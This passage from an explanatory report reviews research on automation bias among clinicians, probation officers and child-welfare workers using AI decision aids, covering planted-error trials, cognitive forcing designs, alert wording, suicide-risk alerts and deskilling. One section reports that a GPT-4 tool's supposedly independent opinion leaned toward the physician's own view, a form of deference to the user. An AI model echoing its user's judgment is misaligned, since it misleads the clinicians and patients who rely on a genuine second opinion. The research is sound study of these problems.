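| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are among the largest effects in the research. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from the good track record.

### The antidepressant experiment

The founding experiment on wrong advice in behavioral health largely excluded complacency. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug for 17 invented patients with depression, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made four of the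 12 wrong. They attributed each recommendation to a different model so that clinicians could not learn to trust or distrust a particular tool.

Five academic psychopharmacologists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician chose.

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. Overall, clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it. They would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation.

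Given these averages, clinicians using a tool that is right in a share *p* of cases have an expected score of 0.384*p* + 0.299(1 − *p*), which equals the unaided 0.357 when *p* is about 0.68. The tool in the experiment was right two thirds of the time, so it did not improve clinicians' average score. A tool that was right 90% of the time would have raised the average only to about 0.376 if clinicians used it in the same way, though they might well rely more on a tool they knew to be good.

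### Why the explanation did not help

Some recommendations came with an explanation. A feature-based explanation highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the prediction. A heuristic explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendations drew on diagnostic codes.

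| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, the only combination significantly below the unaided score of 0.357. The differences between explanation types were not significant, so the experiment does not establish that a feature-based explanation is worse than none. It does show that the explanation failed to protect clinicians, although many designers expect explanations to expose bad recommendations.

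The likely reason is that a list of features supports the recommendation without helping clinicians test it. In one vignette, the wrong advice was venlafaxine, a poor choice because the patient had hypertensive heart disease. A clinician could confirm that all four highlighted facts were in the history and still miss the heart disease if it was not among them. The heuristic explanations included contraindications, which clinicians could check against the patient's history. Jacobs and colleagues add that people tend to find simple explanations more probable, so a short one may persuade more than it should.

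Ryan and colleagues later likewise found that telling physicians more about the AI tool made no difference to their decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment also had little sense that anything had gone wrong. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful (3.40) than correct ones (3.52). An agency would therefore learn very little about whether a tool helps its staff by asking them.

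The absolute scores are hard to interpret. A clinician who picked a fair drug for every patient would have scored 0.5, so the psychiatrists' unaided 0.357 is strikingly low. They may have chosen badly, or the five experts, all from the northeastern United States, may have had preferences that other competent psychiatrists do not share. The clinicians also did the task online for a $20 gift card, and could not ask the patient anything, prescribe a combination of drugs or suggest psychotherapy. The comparison between correct and wrong advice is more reliable because it involves the same clinicians, patients and experts in both conditions.

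### Planted errors and trained physicians

A randomized trial in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025, shows that a substantial training course is not enough to solve the problem, though many agencies hope training will solve it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on the trial's 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training, including instruction in how to evaluate AI output critically.

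Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored each participant's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

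| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages cover all six patients, so they understate the harm. If all the harm fell on the three patients with flawed advice, reasoning scores for those patients dropped by about 28 points. Participants did not have to use the advice, but about 70 percent in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

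Every physician had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced the bias. An untrained group might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that physicians may benefit more from language models after AI-literacy training. But if that is because they use the models more, they will also see more of the errors.

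ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but the researchers introduced the errors, so a better model would not have changed the result. Better models make fewer errors of their own, which helps patients but also gives clinicians more reason to stop checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, found that accuracy ratings beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points.

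### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Experience partly protects clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced specialists relied less on the AI. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

Training may affect whether clinicians accept wrong advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which 21 clinicians assessed real case records, some with suggestions from diagnostic software. When the software was wrong, trainees got every case wrong, while fully trained clinicians got two thirds right. But when the software was correct, the trained clinicians got only 56 percent right, against 69 percent for trainees. The trained clinicians may have avoided bad advice by paying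 little attention to any advice. The published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so these figures are weak evidence at best.

Evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that it did not make specialists abandon correct judgments more often, but it did increase their reliance on the AI and the size of their errors. In the earlier experiment on false confirmation, time pressure weakened the effect. These results could both be true, since a hurried specialist has less time to form an opinion, which leaves less for the AI to confirm and more room for it to supply the answer. Studies outside medicine are also mixed, so it is unsafe to assume that lighter caseloads alone would eliminate automation bias in a clinic or probation office.

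In the pathology experiment, specialists who were confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but those who felt confident when using it relied on it more. Confidence in an AI-assisted decision may therefore come partly from the AI. Similarly, clinicians in the autism study felt confident whether the software was right or wrong.

People also defer more when they cannot easily verify an answer, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A probation officer can check a date in a summary against the file within seconds, but Daniel's counselor has to have a long and uncomfortable conversation to check a low suicide rating.

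The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement between studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs, and the studies that did find it among such experts found much weaker evidence. The mammography study is a clear exception.

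*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart. This is also somewhat reassuring, because it suggests the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial did not measure how often physicians would catch one. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that standard measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians.

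### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment ignored most of the advice, although the study is usually cited as a warning about over-reliance. When the recommendations were correct, following them would have earned a perfect score of 1, but the clinicians scored 0.384. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Yet the extremely familiar clinicians tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful. Clinicians with greater familiarity were also less accurate and more confident. Knowing about AI apparently made these clinicians more dismissive of the advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

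Physicians using language models have also failed to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial with 50 US physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model had a median score of 76 percent and those without one had 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

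Psychiatrists may discount advice because it comes from a machine. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* found that they preferred decision support for depression care when it came from a human. Such caution is reasonable toward an untested tool, but clinicians who distrust all AI advice, like those who trust all of it, avoid judging each recommendation. An agency that trains its staff only to be skeptical may therefore replace blanket trust with blanket distrust.

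### Psychologists, nurses and social workers

Most of this evidence concerns physicians, who make up only a small part of most care teams. The best experiment on psychologists points to confirmation bias more than deference. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students triage recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when they matched their own first judgment, and participants who claimed more expertise were more skeptical of recommendations that didn't match. A psychologist who responds this way could resist a bad recommendation but would also resist one that corrected a mistake. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, has to rely largely on studies of physicians for broader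 claims about automation bias in psychology.

In a pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians on 21 invented general medical cases each. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. They accepted this much wrong advice even though they reported trusting it less. They also learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right, so they could have noticed that the tool was wrong more than half the time. The cases did not involve mental health, and the researchers could not verify that the participants, whom they recruited through a paid online panel, were clinicians.

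The best evidence on social workers comes from child protection, and it is more encouraging. Two randomized trials found that risk scores helped. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that child injuries fell by 29 percent when workers had access to an algorithm. Workers also looked more closely at the other information the algorithm emphasized, so a tool can widen the search for facts as well as narrow it. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer new reports of maltreatment followed.

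In Allegheny, another Pennsylvania county, a fault created an accidental version of the planted-error experiment by showing miscalculated scores to staff on the county's child abuse hotline. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that staff were more likely to send a case for investigation when the displayed score was lower than it should have been. They seem to have used other information about the family to make up for part of the error.

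The closest look at a team is *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a study of Douglas County, Colorado, where groups of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. It analyzed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which came with a score from 1 to 20, and found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their judgment, they explained it away by pointing out that the tool relied heavily on family history and lacked context. Their doubts were reasonable, since even a child with the top score had only a 35 percent chance of removal from the home within two years.

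The county had only just introduced the tool, so its caseworkers had not had time to become complacent, and nobody had planted errors. Apparently nobody has yet run a planted-error experiment with crisis-line counselors, probation officers or a treatment court team, so any estimate of how often they would accept wrong advice is a guess based on other professions.

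## Interface designs that prompt independent judgment

Clinicians still accepted wrong advice despite training in the Pakistani trial and explanations in the antidepressant experiment. Many researchers have therefore turned to the design of the screen and the order in which it presents information. Their main idea is *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes the user think before seeing or accepting the tool's answer.

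The idea of prompting people to think for themselves is older than AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who are about to settle on the obvious answer. Studies of diagnosis suggest that such interruptions work better than teaching clinicians about bias in advance, perhaps because they come while the clinician is deciding.

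### Making the user wait, click or choose first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Because judges and clinicians are hard to recruit, the researchers used 199 online participants. For each question, participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognize the main ingredient and gave wrong advice.

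Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first, which they could revise after seeing the suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
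| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI's advice was wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether making people choose an answer before they see the advice works better than making them wait for it.

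Forcing also has a price when the tool is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing steps made people rely less on correct suggestions too. The averages in the table imply that participants picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time when good advice appeared at once and about 67 percent of the time when it came with a forcing step. Forcing therefore gained about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If *p* is the share of cases in which the tool is right, the gain and the loss balance when

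19 × (1 − *p*) = 5 × *p*

which gives a *p* of about 0.8. This is a rough figure, because it depends on a small gap between rounded averages. Still, it shows why forcing can lower the average score of someone using a very accurate tool. A clinic might accept that loss for suicide risk, where believing a wrong "low" is far worse than doubting a correct one. It would make little sense for a tool that fills in appointment dates.

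In the test closest to mental health work, described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. One possible reason is that people can find the answer by looking longer at a photo of a meal, but may learn nothing more by spending longer on a short description of a stranger in crisis.

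### Recording a view before seeing the advice

A care team could quite easily adopt the choose-first design, in which a counselor rates a client's suicide risk and saves the rating before the software shows its own. She can then keep or change hers.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest clinical trial of having clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult general medical cases, using a version of GPT-4 customized for the trial. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group wrote down a diagnosis, pasted it into the chat with the case, and then read the AI's opinion.

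Physicians scored 75 percent on their own, 82 percent when they wrote down their view before seeing the AI's, and 85 percent when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by about 9 points, and it was also a little faster. When six physicians in the other group who did not follow the instructions were excluded, writing a view first took about 92 seconds more per case.

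The AI alone scored at least 87 percent in this trial and nobody planted errors, so the results show how much recording a view first lowers scores when the tool is good. When the advice is usually better than the user's own answer, any step that strengthens the user's attachment to that answer will lower scores. The trial couldn't show how much the design protects people when the tool is wrong.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways for 19 veterinary radiologists to read scans with an AI: judging the scan before seeing the AI's advice, or seeing the advice first. Both took about the same time. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but its advice improved their diagnoses only marginally because they also followed it when it was wrong.

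Everett and colleagues noticed a more basic problem in the transcripts. They had instructed the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's view, but the case and the physician's view were in the same message, and the AI's "independent" opinion appeared to lean toward what the physician had written. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same effect, which can pull the AI toward a clinician's mistake as easily as toward a correct diagnosis. A counselor who rates Daniel's risk as low might then get a second opinion that partly repeats her own, stated with more confidence.

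A better-worded instruction probably won't solve this. The software should generate and store its rating before the model receives the counselor's, then show it after she has saved hers. This is a small engineering change, and an agency can ask a vendor whether its product works that way.

Some clinicians will also dislike having their first view on file. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, clinicians worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation saved in the patient's record. A saved first view shows every disagreement and every change of mind. But it also gives an agency a record of what staff thought before the tool influenced them, which the Georgia parole data lacked.

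### Evidence for and against each option

Miller argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that cognitive forcing does not go far enough. Hiding a recommendation for 30 seconds still leads the user to one answer and gives reasons only for that answer. Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, makes no recommendation. Daniel's probation officer would see each option, such as weekly or monthly reporting, with the facts for and against it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend."

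*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working example for skin cancer. The user looks at a photo of a lesion and sees the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. The tool is based on a measure called the *weight of evidence*, which compares how common a sign is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

weight = log₂ (share with the sign if true ÷ share with the sign if false)

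These invented numbers show how it would work for a suicidal crisis. Suppose 20 percent of people in crisis have given away possessions, compared with 5 percent of other people. The ratio is 4, so the sign has a weight of +2. Suppose also that 30 percent of people in crisis live with a relative, compared with 60 percent of others. That ratio is one half, so the weight is −1. The weights add up to +1, which doubles the odds of a crisis if the signs are independent of each other. Daniel's counselor could see both weights and dispute either one. She might point out that living with his sister protects him much less if his sister is about to lose her lease.

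Few agencies know how common such signs are among their own clients. If a vendor used a language model to supply the missing numbers, the screen would present guesses as measurements.

The experimental evidence so far is disappointing. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compared people who saw evidence for and against each option with people who had no AI and people who saw both evidence and a recommendation. The evidence-only design did not significantly improve decisions, and participants made little use of the evidence. The screen hid the evidence until they asked for it, so displaying it from the start might help, though tired officers might still skip it. The design also takes more effort to use than a simple recommendation, which many users will prefer.

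### A tool that argues the other side

A tool can also wait for the professional to decide and then show the case against that decision. If the counselor rates Daniel's risk as low, the screen lists the best reasons for rating it high. This design descends from the medical time-out in which a doctor has to rule out an alternative diagnosis.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave its own opinion, then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and criticized both views. After physicians revised their answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Fourteen of the 43 physicians in this group typed nothing to the AI beyond what the task required, yet all 14 changed something in their answers. They may have read the criticism carefully and agreed with it, or they may have given in.

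The trial can't separate the effect of the criticism from that of a good second opinion. An opposing argument could also lead a counselor to abandon a correct judgment, since a language model can argue the wrong side just as fluently as the right one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses on screen, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

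The safest design would probably cite only facts that staff can check in the file. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. Staff can check "His sister phoned on Monday and said he had given away his tools" in seconds, but checking "His overall presentation is consistent with elevated risk" could take an hour.

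### Showing uncertainty or giving no answer

Many designers put a confidence figure next to the advice. This adds no step and takes the user almost no effort, but it may not help much. In the food experiment, one group saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low. That group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestion and an explanation.

Accuracy ratings did help physicians in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial, possibly because a physician who sees a low rating knows how to check the recommendation, while someone estimating carbohydrates from a photo does not.

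A confidence figure is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 70 percent of the answers marked "70 percent confident" turn out to be right. Staff also have to know what to do with it. One clinician in the medical emergency study asked of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Confidence figures are harder to interpret for rare events. A suicide model may issue its most urgent alert at a probability of 2 percent, which looks reassuring to staff who have not been told how the scale works.

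A tool can also give no answer when it is too uncertain. Clinicians may take that as reassurance, because a blank space on the screen looks much like "nothing found." If the clinic's software cannot estimate Daniel's risk because he missed his last three appointments, it should display that reason and prompt someone to call him.

General warnings may help as well. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warning people about an AI's possible errors reduced how much of its bias they adopted. Warnings are easy to add, but people tend to stop reading them.

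### Questions instead of finished drafts

A language model can write Daniel's whole case summary, and a crisis-line copilot can suggest a complete reply to a caller, so the user only has to approve or edit the text. A tool could instead supply parts of the text or ask questions. It might pull the relevant quotations from a supervision meeting and leave the officer to write the conclusion, or ask, "Did he say whether he is still taking his medication?"

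The best available experiments on partial explanations used simple tasks. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested answer with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. People who got a partial explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got none, but people who got a full explanation accepted the fewest.

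More detail makes a mistake in a planned route easier to find, because anyone can check a complete route by adding up the distances. But if a finished interview note for a pre-sentence report omits the defendant's remark about a suicide attempt, nothing on the page shows the omission, so a finished draft isn't necessarily safer. The officer has a better chance of remembering the remark if the software prompts for what the defendant said about self-harm before it shows any text.

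Agencies may dislike forcing designs, which require users to think for themselves, because a finished draft saves more time. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of the roles people give to language models, also cautions that these designs can backfire in some settings by adding to automation bias or to physicians' existing alert fatigue.

### Alerts that flag and alerts that instruct

The wording of an alert may matter more than any extra step. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

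Some participants got advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased to recommend police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a *prescriptive* recommendation to call the police or a *descriptive* flag marking the call as carrying a risk of violence. Both forms contained the same information, because the flag appeared exactly when the model would have recommended police.

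The table shows how strongly the advice influenced the clinicians. An odds ratio of 1 means no influence, and a ratio of 2 means that advice favoring police involvement doubled the odds that clinicians would call the police.

| What clinicians saw | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| "You should call for police help" | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| "Flagged for risk of violence" | 1.57 | 0.87 (no significant influence) |

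Without AI, clinicians were no more likely to send police to Black or Muslim men. With biased instructions from the AI, their odds of doing so were about 50 percent higher for both groups, but with biased flags there was no significant difference. Medical experience did not protect the clinicians from the biased instructions, and members of the public responded similarly.

Flags also have a drawback, because they weakened the influence of the unbiased model as well. The summaries stated each man's race outright, which may have made participants more wary, and the clinicians were hospital staff rather than crisis-line counselors. This is still the closest experiment to a crisis line, and it suggests that a tool should report what it has detected and leave the choice of response to the counselor.

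An alert can also prompt an assessment. If the clinic's software prompts Daniel's counselor to ask him about suicide, his answer gives the counselor new evidence. A false alarm takes a few minutes and perhaps an awkward conversation, which usually reveals that the alarm was false. A verdict such as "low risk, reduce contact" has no such check, because a team that follows it has less contact with the client and so learns less.

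The response to an alert matters as much as its wording. *Doubt or punish*, a study of a violence-prediction pilot in two Dutch acute psychiatric clinics, found that nurses approach possible violence with doubt and precaution. Staff on such wards can isolate or sedate a patient. If they isolate someone because of a high score, without a nurse first talking with the patient, the score replaces the assessment it could have prompted.

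### The Vanderbilt alert trial

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports the best trial of an alert that prompts clinicians for an assessment. The trial, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, took place in three neurology clinics that did not screen everyone for suicide risk. A statistical model used each patient's diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2 percent or higher, the system randomly chose one of two ways to inform the clinician.

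Half of the flagged visits triggered a pop-up that interrupted the clinician. In the other half, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician could open the same pop-up by hovering over them.

| | Pop-up | Passive icon | Same clinics a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or comparable visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
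| Risk assessment in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The first result is the famous one, but the third row is more sobering, because only about half of the clinicians who clicked that they would screen left any record of doing it. Some may have asked without writing it down, and others may have clicked because it was the quickest way to clear the screen. The documented screening rate, 22 percent, is still nearly three times the previous year's.

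Results with the icon were worse than they had been a year earlier with no tool. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured the earlier year by searching notes for particular phrases, but an icon in a side panel isn't enough.

The trial can't show whether the alerts prevented any suicides. The hospital's records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group during the following 30 days. Taken literally, the model's average estimate of a little over 3 percent implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model overestimated the risk for neurology patients or the records missed what happened to them elsewhere.

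*Alert fatigue* sets in when staff see so many alerts that they start dismissing them unread. In earlier testing, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one in 23 flagged patients later reported suicidal thoughts, so most alerts would be for patients who did not. The trial produced only 289 pop-ups in six months for 71 clinicians, about four each, which was too few to test for alert fatigue.

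*Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* found that the extra work depends on the threshold, how the system handles repeat alerts for the same patient, and how many of the patients staff already knew to be at risk. Lowering the threshold can mean that clinicians reach fewer at-risk patients. Suppose a hypothetical clinic's alerts cover 10 at-risk patients and clinicians respond to 42 percent of alerts, so they reach about four of the 10. A lower threshold doubles the number of alerts and covers 15 at-risk patients. If the response rate then falls below 28 percent, clinicians will reach fewer of these patients than before.

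Patients whom the model doesn't flag are the other limit on the benefit. In the trial, 92 percent of visits produced no alert. Walsh and colleagues studied only flagged visits, so the trial can't show whether clinicians became less likely to ask other patients about suicide risk. Over time, staff could easily start treating the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, which leads to omission errors. Psychiatric Times' *Requiring AI-Driven Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026) reports evidence that combining standard questions for every patient with a model may identify near-term risk better than either does alone. Alerts are safest as an extra reason to ask, in addition to routine questions that staff ask whether or not an alert appears.

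### Daniel's reassessment on two screens

Daniel's probation officer could meet his low score and his sister's warning on either of two invented screens.

| | Screen that invites agreement | Screen that asks first |
|---|---|---|
| What appears first | "LOW RISK: move to monthly reporting," in green | "What has changed for Daniel since his last assessment?" above a list of recent calls and messages |
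| First step | Click "Accept" | Write a sentence, choose how often he should report, and save |
| When the score appears | Immediately | After the officer saves, next to the officer's choice |
| How the screen labels it | "Low risk" | "Low risk of a new offense. Does not estimate suicide risk." |
| To agree with the tool | One click | One sentence of reasons |
| To disagree | A form and a supervisor's approval | One sentence of reasons |

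On the first screen, the sister's call is in a contact log the officer has no particular reason to open. Agreeing with the score takes a second, while disagreeing takes ten minutes, so on a busy day the decision is effectively made by default. On the second screen, the officer sees the call and writes it down before the word "low" appears. The label also makes clear that the score has no bearing on the sister's concern. The officer should phone Daniel's counselor next, whichever reporting schedule the team chooses.

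The second screen combines designs that no trial has tested together. An officer in a hurry could defeat it by typing "no change."

### Does friction annoy people and wear off?

Vendors and managers often object that staff hate extra steps, and some evidence supports them. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, and that people tended to perform worst when the advice was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted most. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 US workers and 197 developers, found that workers wanted straightforward, tolerant AI tools and often saw the strictness that developers favored as needless friction.

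The dislike was milder than this implies. Asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants in the food experiment gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the designs that showed the suggestion at once, a difference that could be due to chance. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may accept friction more readily, partly because of the kind of people who do such work. That is plausible, though a probation officer with a heavy caseload may have no more patience for it than other people.

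Forcing may also help some staff more than others, depending on their *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the whole food task right 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without it. People low in it got 6 percent with forcing and 3 percent without, a difference that could be chance. Both groups improved about equally on the easier half of the task, picking the ingredient. In a study of loan decisions, Cau (2025) found no difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait. The evidence is too mixed to justify giving different staff different screens.

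Almost no one has run a trial long enough to test whether these prompts lose their effect as people get used to them. The food experiment took about 15 minutes and the physicians' trial an hour. There is good reason to expect some decline. Daniel's probation officer stopped reading meeting summaries after forty good ones, and an officer who has answered the same question forty times may answer it the next time without thinking. The Vanderbilt clinicians who clicked "screen" and recorded nothing may already have been doing something similar.

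Agencies can slow this down by using forcing steps rarely, on decisions that are hard to reverse or that reduce contact with someone. They can also make the step useful by adding the officer's first sentence about Daniel to the case note, where it replaces typing the officer would have had to do anyway. The added time is then fairly small. Adding 92 seconds, as in the physicians' trial, to each of 20 cases would take a treatment court team about half an hour a week. Adding it to every transcribed probation meeting would take about 15 percent of the ten minutes that the Ministry of Justice assumes each transcript saves.

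## How skills are lost and how they can be built

Daniel's counselor learned to ask about suicide by doing it several hundred times. In her first year, a supervisor listened in and told her when she had changed the subject too early. Now and then she learned from a client's crisis that she had missed something. She needed both the repetition and feedback on each attempt.

A decision aid can take away either practice or feedback. If the software suggests the questions, she practices reading them out instead of thinking of them. If it also supplies the risk rating, she loses feedback on her own judgment, because when a rating is wrong, she learns that the software was wrong but not what she would have concluded herself.

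An experienced counselor can lose a skill she already has. This deskilling would show up as a decline from her own past performance, and she might recover with practice. A trainee who starts work with the software already running may never develop the skill. This never-skilling would be visible only to someone who compared the trainee with colleagues who had learned without the tool, and the trainee would have no old habit to revive.

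### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI use comes from endoscopy. Neither criminal justice nor behavioral health has a comparable one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

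Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021. The centers were taking part in a randomized trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each center after the change so that doctors had time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

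| | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The bottom row of the table shows that doctors using the software found no more adenomas than they had found without it a few months earlier. The drop from 28.4 to 25.3 percent could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Someone who compared only the two later rows would credit the software with an improvement of about 3 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit reported in randomized trials of this software arises in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group have been using it on other days.

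### Other explanations for the fall

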